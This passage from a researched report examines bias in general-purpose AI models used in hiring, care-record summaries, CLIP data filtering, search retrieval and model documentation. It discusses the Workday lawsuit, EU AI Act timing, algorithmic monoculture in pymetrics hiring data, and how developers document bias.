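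The job titles also differed, with sales strategists in one set and patient care coordinators in the other, so an ordinary job stereotype could be affecting the scores. When the researchers removed the titles, women's scores still changed by 0.69 and men's by 0.28. The change was statistically significant for women but not for men, which is weaker evidence of a gender difference than a direct test of whether the two changes differ.

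For race, each job had one advertisement that welcomed applicants from under-represented groups and one that asked for things like a "seamless cultural fit". These are the average scores:

| Race in the prompt | Inclusive wording | "Cultural fit" wording |
|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 |
| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 |

Scores fell most for Black people, which Kitahara and Yamaguchi interpret as a penalty. But White people had the lowest average score with both wordings, so on average the other groups lost some of their lead and still scored higher. With the "cultural fit" wording, however, Mistral scored the other groups 1.27 points below White people.

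The effects would probably be smaller with real applications. Kitahara and Yamaguchi note that a model given almost no information about a person except race has little else to base its answer on. Employers should test a model with their own job advertisements, since it may favour different groups depending on the text.

### Does it help to remove names?

Wilson and Caliskan warn that deleting names from résumés before screening to prevent bias still leaves other signals, such as schools, places and word choice. They cite a finding that women's résumés more often contain words like "cared" and "volunteered", while men's more often contain words like "repaired" and "competed".

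Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, measured how much gender information embeddings retain. They used nine embedding models, including BERT and the widely downloaded all-MiniLM-L6-v2, on 24,000 artificial CVs with short biographies. They trained a separate program to predict each person's gender from the embedding and some other details of the CV. With the original biographies, it was right 97% to 99.5% of the time, depending on the embedding model. With names, pronouns and titles removed, it was still right 75% to 80% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing. This shows that gender information is available, but not that a plain similarity search would use it.

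The researchers also trained a scorer on top of each embedding model to rate applicants. This added training means the system was not used as downloaded, and the scores it learned from were deliberately biased against women to imitate employers' past decisions. The bias in its ratings therefore cannot be attributed to the embeddings alone.

The dataset also contains unbiased scores, which place 49 men and 51 women in the top 100 applicants. With all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and the original biographies, the scorer's top 100 included 45 of those men but only 20 of those women. When names and other explicit signs of gender were removed, it included 41 of the men and 32 of the women. With a more complicated method, training the scorer to discard information about gender, it included 28 of the women when the biographies were left unchanged. Removing explicit signs of gender is therefore an easy and useful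 step, but an incomplete one.

### Do human reviewers correct the model?

Employers often use a model to make recommendations and leave the decision to a person. This protects applicants only if the person sometimes disagrees with the model. In a 2025 experiment that Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe, Wilson and colleagues had 528 people screen résumés with advice from simulated assistants that preferred applicants of a particular race. Even when the assistant was moderately biased, people followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time.

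"Up to" means this is the highest figure, and people would have chosen some of the same applicants without advice. Still, the result is a good reason not to count on a reviewer to notice bias. A reviewer usually sees one shortlist at a time, and a gap of two percentage points is invisible in a list of ten names. In an embedding search, the reviewer may never see the applicants below the cut-off.

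### The Workday lawsuit

The best-known court case about automated hiring concerns Workday, an American company whose software employers use to handle applications. Derek Mobley sued it in 2023, claiming that its software discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, 2026, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*). He says the software kept him out of more than 100 jobs (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*). In June 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the discrimination claims (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). The ruling lets the case continue but doesn't decide whether anyone suffered discrimination.

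The parties now dispute which applicants can sue together. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed older applicants to join a collective claim about age, and more than 15,000 have done so. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to break up this group and to reject wider classes based on race, sex, age and disability, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The hearing is set for March 9, 2027.

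Workday argues that employers make the decisions and that most of the 15,000 applicants have no evidence that its AI features ever scored them. It also says that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. The court has not ruled on these arguments.

Nobody has shown that the case against Workday concerns an unadapted model. The three disputed features compare résumés with job postings, measure how well an application fits a vacancy, and find past applicants for recruiters. According to Workday, two different companies built the features and trained them on different data. They could be systems trained specifically for hiring, or general models with something added. The audits of general models therefore can't show what Workday's software did, and a verdict against Workday wouldn't show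 that general models discriminate.

The case also shows how hard it is to prove bias from outside. A rejected applicant sees only one result, while a researcher with access to a model can submit the same résumé under thousands of names. Bot Mutiny reports that, according to Workday, the applicants' expert did not analyse age because the data the two sides exchanged contain no ages.

### The law on automated hiring

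The European Union's AI Act classifies software that sorts CVs for recruitment as "high-risk" (European Commission, *AI Act*). This category brings duties such as documented risk management, checks on data and human oversight. The duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date for hiring systems to December 2, 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

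Systems in use before that date are exempt until someone changes their design significantly, although public authorities have to comply by August 2, 2030. This could matter for employers who use a hosted assistant, since its developer may replace the model several times a year. The regulation's wording is unclear about which replacements count as a significant change.

The developer of a general assistant may never have intended it for hiring, which raises the question of who is responsible when it is used that way. According to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026), a company that repurposes someone else's system for a high-risk use takes on the duties of a provider, which are heavier than those of a user. On that reading, an employer who writes a screening prompt for a general assistant could become responsible for testing it.

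The amended law also makes it easier to test for bias. An employer needs data on applicants' ethnic origin to compare outcomes between groups, but data protection law restricts the use of such data. The original AI Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to process it to detect bias, in exceptional cases and with strict safeguards. The 2026 regulation extends this permission to companies that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems.

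The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act, but its ordinary discrimination law applies whether a person or a program rejects the applicant. Some states and cities have added their own rules. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, as Gao and colleagues note. In Connecticut, a law in effect since October 1, 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). An employer there can't escape a claim by saying it only used a popular model as downloaded.

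## How does the setting of use turn a bias into harm?

The small gaps between names in the hiring audits matter because a job is at stake and one employer may process thousands of applications. The same gaps in a program that recommends films would cost hardly anyone anything. A rough way to compare uses of a model is to multiply four factors:

harm = *n* × *k* × *c* × *v*

Here *n* is the number of times people use the model, and *k* is the number of people each use affects. The factor *c* is the share of those people for whom the bias makes the outcome worse, and *v* is the average loss to each of them. Download counts are a rough guide to *n* but contain no information about the other three.

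The following example is invented. A shop-search model has a million downloads, and because of its bias a customer occasionally sees a slightly worse product. A summarising model has only 40 downloads, but councils use it to prepare decisions about care for older people.

| | Shop search | Care summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads | 1,000,000 | 40 |
| Uses per year (*n*) | 500 million | 200,000 |
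| People per use (*k*) | 1 | 1 |
| Share who lose something (*c*) | 0.1% | 1% |
| Average loss (*v*) | £0.01 | £2,000 |
| Harm per year | £5,000 | £4 million |

In this illustration, the model with few downloads does 800 times as much harm. If each worse search cost the customer £8 instead of a penny, the two models would do equal harm, so the total harm depends on the stakes of each use as well as how often people use the model.

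The formula leaves out representational harm, such as a demeaning label on a photograph, which has no obvious price. The total also doesn't show who bears the loss. In the example, 2,000 people could each lose £2,000 worth of care, or 200 people could each lose £20,000 worth.

### Summaries of care records

Organisations in the UK and the US already use language models to summarise long case notes. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested whether such summaries change when only the person's gender changes. The study used social workers' descriptions, of up to 500 words each, of 617 older people in London. Llama 3 wrote a second version of each description with the gender swapped ("Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith"). Rickman left out records that would make no sense after the swap, such as those that mentioned a mastectomy. Two models from 2019,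 BART and T5, and two from 2024, Llama 3 8B and Google's Gemma 7B, then summarised both versions at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries.

Llama 3's summaries of men and women did not differ significantly in tone, topics or individual words. Gemma's did. These are counts of some of the words it used:

| Words in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
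| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |

The last row reflects a tendency to open women's summaries with a remark about the document ("The text describes…") instead of the woman's condition. In one pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned only "health complications". Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which a model had invented a diagnosis, so the difference came mostly from models leaving out women's illnesses rather than inventing men's.

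Care services go to people according to need, so a positive summary that omits an illness could deprive a woman of support. A tester who treated a negative tone as a sign of bias would have missed this risk. Both of Rickman's measures of tone rated Gemma's summaries of women as more positive, so the tester would have concluded that Gemma was unfair to men.

The differences in health terms are modest, at about 5% for physical health and 8% for mental health. They are also less certain than the statistical test suggests, because it pools six summaries of each record that probably repeat much of the same content. The results for single words are somewhat firmer, because Rickman also required them to hold in comparisons between versions of the same record. Rickman cites other research that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised Wikipedia content, so the model's good result on care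 records may not carry over to other work.

Rickman did not observe any decisions about care. A social worker who visits the person will notice things the summary omits, but Rickman thinks it would be optimistic to expect the visit to cancel the effect entirely.

### CLIP as a filter for training data

A care summary affects one person, but a single run of a data filter can affect everyone who uses the models trained on the filtered data. One downloaded copy of CLIP can be used billions of times in such a run. The makers of DataComp, a public dataset that began with 12.8 billion image-caption pairs, used CLIP to discard pictures whose captions didn't match, as LAION's makers had done.

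Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, repeated the filtering on a smaller version of DataComp's collection with 12.8 million pairs. They kept the 30% of pairs whose picture and caption had the most similar embeddings, then compared how often pairs about different groups passed. To estimate gender, they ran Amazon's face-analysis software on a sample and used about 11,000 pictures that showed a single face. Before filtering, there were 42.1% more pictures of men than of women. Afterwards there were 63.9% more, so women's share fell from 41% to 38%.

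Among people under 20, girls passed more often than boys, but among older people, men passed more often than women. Captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" and "transgender" passed much less often than captions with other identity words. English captions had the highest pass rate of any language, at 48%, as one would expect from a model trained on English.

Hong and colleagues call the general pattern "exclusion amplification", meaning that the filter removes a larger share of groups that were already rare. Their figures for race fit this pattern poorly. White faces made up 67% of the pictures before filtering, yet they passed less often than Latino and Black faces, and Asian faces passed least often. These figures are rough because the researchers used CLIP's own embeddings to assign race.

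Differences in captions could also explain some of the gap between men and women. Some websites caption their pictures accurately, and others fill the captions with search terms. If pictures of men come more often from sites with accurate captions, they will pass the filter more often even if CLIP treats men and women alike. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion, which have tens of millions of users, were trained on data filtered by CLIP. How much this filtering changed their images is unknown.

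### Search results that depend on how people write

People reveal things about themselves in how they phrase a search. *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (Tang, Deas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these signals change the results from five embedding models and a conventional keyword search program.

The first test used about 17,000 news articles, with equal numbers from left-leaning and right-leaning sources. A language model wrote 3,723 pairs of queries. Both queries in a pair asked about the same aspect of the same story, one from a left-leaning and one from a right-leaning viewpoint. The researchers measured the political lean of the top ten results as

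lean = (right-leaning articles − left-leaning articles) / 10

All six systems returned more articles that matched the query's politics. The lean of the results differed by an average of 0.023 to 0.045 between right-leaning and left-leaning queries. Replacing one left-leaning article with a right-leaning one changes the lean by 0.2, so this difference amounts to one replaced article in every four to nine searches.

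The second test used 112,165 replies from doctors to patients' questions on a health website. Tang and colleagues took 4,999 questions in standard English and used software to rewrite each one three times with features of African American English. They scored each search as 1 divided by the rank of the doctor's original reply in the results. All six systems scored lower on the rewritten questions, by 0.023 to 0.051 on average. A drop of 0.05 is equivalent to the right answer slipping from first to second place in one search out of ten.

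Real questions that a classifier identified as African American English also scored lower than real questions in standard English, by 0.034 to 0.091, and the gap was significant for five of the six systems. Each version of the health test has a weakness. The rewriting software added errors as well as dialect, as in "how might can that renal functions be monitored". The real questions came from different patients with different complaints, some of which may be harder to match with an answer. Tang and colleagues rely on the agreement between the two versions.

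They also tried to show that the embedding models respond to a writer's identity and not just to vocabulary. With the artificial queries, most of the gap remained after they adjusted for how typical each query's words were of one group. But most of the gap also remained for the keyword program, which can only match words. The adjustment evidently misses some effects of vocabulary, so a remaining gap doesn't prove that a model responds to identity.

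Whether these differences are harmful depends on the purpose of the search. Some readers want news that shares their outlook, although Tang and colleagues worry that such news deepens political division. But nobody benefits when a health question in African American English gets a worse answer. However, the study scored only the doctor's original reply, so another highly ranked reply might have helped the patient just as well.

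Search results can also change the bias of an assistant that reads them before it answers. Parihar and Cheng (2026), in *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, gave Llama 3 8B sentences from CrowS-Pairs, StereoSet and WinoBias, with and without five retrieved passages. The passages reduced bias in nine of ten categories, and the overall bias score fell from 2.72 to about 2.3. When they also told the model to reason step by step, the score rose to between 3.4 and 3.5, higher than without passages. They ran each test only once. Reasoning had the opposite effect on Claude in Apsel and Jones's tests, so its effect seems to vary with the model and the test.

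### When many organisations depend on one model

If employers screen applicants in different ways, a person whom one employer rejects unfairly can try the next. Kleinberg and Raghavan, in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), describe the concern that an applicant could get locked out of a whole market if everyone used the same algorithm. They call such shared dependence algorithmic monoculture. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, named the possible result outcome homogenisation and proposed a measure:

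*H* = share of people whom every system fails / product of the systems' failure rates

Suppose three employers each reject half of the same applicants. If their decisions are unrelated, 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% of applicants get three rejections, and *H* is 1. If 20% get three rejections, *H* is 0.2 / 0.125 = 1.6. If all three employers use the same model in the same way, half the applicants get three rejections and *H* is 4. Each employer rejects half of its applicants in all three cases, so nobody could detect the difference by auditing one employer.

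In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues tested whether shared training data increases *H*. In one experiment, they used US census records to train three models, which predicted whether people had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line, and whether they had health insurance. The models were trained either on the same people's records or on three separate sets. Across several datasets and types of model, sharing the data generally increased the number of people for whom every prediction was wrong, although the models' error rates hardly changed. The effect was larger for individuals than for racial groups, where *H* stayed close to 1. Most bias tests would miss this effect because they compare groups.

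The results for shared pretrained models were mixed. The researchers built classifiers to detect earrings and necklaces in celebrity photographs. They expected failures to overlap most when the classifiers were built on CLIP, but found the most overlap when they trained the classifiers from scratch. Among the classifiers built on CLIP, failures overlapped more when the researchers used its embeddings unchanged than when they fine-tuned it. They found the same difference with RoBERTa on four text tasks. This suggests that failures may overlap more when organisations leave a shared model unchanged. But failing to detect an earring does not harm anyone, and the experiments did not include prompting or plain embedding search.

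*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence about real people. It uses records from pymetrics, a company that scores job applicants on how they play online games. The records cover 3.4 million applicants and 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. Pymetrics trained its models specifically for its clients, so they were not pretrained models used as downloaded. But the models share a supplier and most of the games, and an applicant's results stay on file for 330 days.

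Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% were recommended for none, as were 4% of those who applied for ten. On average, the models rejected 41.8% of applications. If every position had that rejection rate and the decisions were independent, only about 0.02% of people who applied for ten positions would be rejected for all of them. The study's own calculation, which allows for differences between positions, also shows significantly more complete rejections than chance would produce.

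Part of this excess would probably exist without a shared supplier, because some applicants suit the jobs less well and would do badly everywhere even if every employer judged them independently. In the 2026 study, Bommasani and colleagues defend their comparison by citing an earlier experiment, in which researchers sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large companies and complete failures were about as common as chance predicts. But the researchers had made the applications about equally attractive, which removed the differences in quality that could make rejections overlap.

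At the researchers' request, pymetrics ran 939 applicants through 495 of its models, and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52. In a simulation of more realistic applications, people needed to apply for 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been unrelated.

An average over many settings can hide harm. In the same records, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants overall, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. But 10.6% of positions, taken individually, violated the rule for Black applicants, and those positions received 26% of all applications from Black people. About 60% of applicants had not stated their race, so the true extent of the harm is uncertain.

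In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that relying on one algorithm makes it more likely that someone gets excluded everywhere. They also argue that a single system could combine many algorithms and perform at least as well as the separate ones. Whether this would help a person whom every employer now rejects depends on how the system combines the algorithms.

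Using different models spreads mistakes across different people only if the models have different biases. *Bias in Text Embedding Models* (Rakivnenko, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) compared how nine models associate jobs with gendered words. Many of the models linked nurses with women and managers with men. But a model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence linked "sheriff" with women, and Llama 2 70B placed every job closer to "woman" and "girl" than to "man" and "boy". The scores don't correct for how close the gendered words are to other words in general, so the Llama result may have little to do with jobs. Choosing different models could still spread some errors, but it would not remove the stereotypes the models share.

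### How developers document bias

Developers can warn users about bias in a model card, but the warning helps only if users follow it. Hong and colleagues point out that OpenAI's card for CLIP rules out any deployed use, yet dataset builders used CLIP to filter data for models that people then deployed.

Many cards contain no warning. Pepe, Nardone and colleagues (2024), in *How do Hugging Face Models Document Datasets, Bias, and Licenses?*, read the cards of 389 models, chosen from the most downloaded of each type in February 2023. Only 72 (18%) described a possible bias. Gender was the most common subject, in 32 cards, followed by offensive language and occupational or social bias. None of the 62 cards for reinforcement learning models, which learn by trial and error, mentioned bias. Excluding them, the share is 22%.

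The warnings also vary in usefulness. The card for one model that classifies text as positive or negative gives a concrete test with the sentence "This film was filmed in COUNTRY". The probability of "positive" is 0.89 for France and 0.08 for Afghanistan. The card for OPT-125M describes the limitations of OPT-175B, which is 1,400 times as large, so a user of the small model learns little from it.

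Warnings are rarer still in the library as a whole. In *Responsible AI in the OSS*, Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues scanned 456,545 usable models on Hugging Face in June 2024. Excluding text that the site's templates fill in automatically, they found performance results for 15.9% of the models and a section on risks, limitations or bias for 2.2%.

The difference between 18% and 2.2% suggests that developers document popular models better, although the two teams used different methods. Pepe and colleagues read each card and looked for any mention of bias, while Chakraborti and colleagues used software to detect a completed section on a wider range of risks. In a closer analysis of 7,092 models with public training data, models with more likes more often had such a section, but the number of Hugging Face apps using a model made no clear difference.

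Among 789 language models that competed on a Hugging Face leaderboard, an increase in accuracy of one standard deviation was associated with 53% lower odds of having risk documentation. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that competition for high scores draws attention away from safety, but their data can't establish that cause.

Even a thorough model card covers only part of the problem. Google could have warned in Gemma's card that the model describes women's illnesses less directly than men's, but it could not have known which councils would use the summaries or how much weight social workers would give them. Only the organisation that uses the model can find that out.

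### Harm observed in people and harm inferred from tests

Most harm from general models is inferred from their output. Researchers measure a difference in the output and then consider what would follow if somebody acted on it. Rickman used real care records but had no data on care decisions. Tang and colleagues used real health questions but did not follow the patients who asked them. In *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (Akhras, Antaki and colleagues, 2026), three specialists rated GPT-4o's answers to questions designed to bring out bias. *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases in the Content and Quality* also uses simulation, with nursing care written by a model. Studies like these can show that a model treats groups differently, but they don't measure how often staff follow the output or what a patient loses when they do, so *c* and *v* in the formula remain guesses.

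The pymetrics study comes much closer because it uses the recommendations that real applicants received. But Bommasani and colleagues had to treat a missing recommendation as a rejection, reasoning that employers with thousands of applicants rarely consider those who aren't recommended. They describe their dataset as the first to show real algorithmic outcomes for the same applicant at several employers. Published evidence about what happened to real people seems even scarcer for general models used as downloaded.

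One reason is that researchers have limited access to the records, which employers, councils and software companies hold. Pymetrics, for example, shared its data only under a non-disclosure agreement and for a limited time. A council could produce much better evidence by first introducing model-written summaries in some randomly chosen teams. It could then compare the hours of care that men and women with similar needs received in those teams and in the others.
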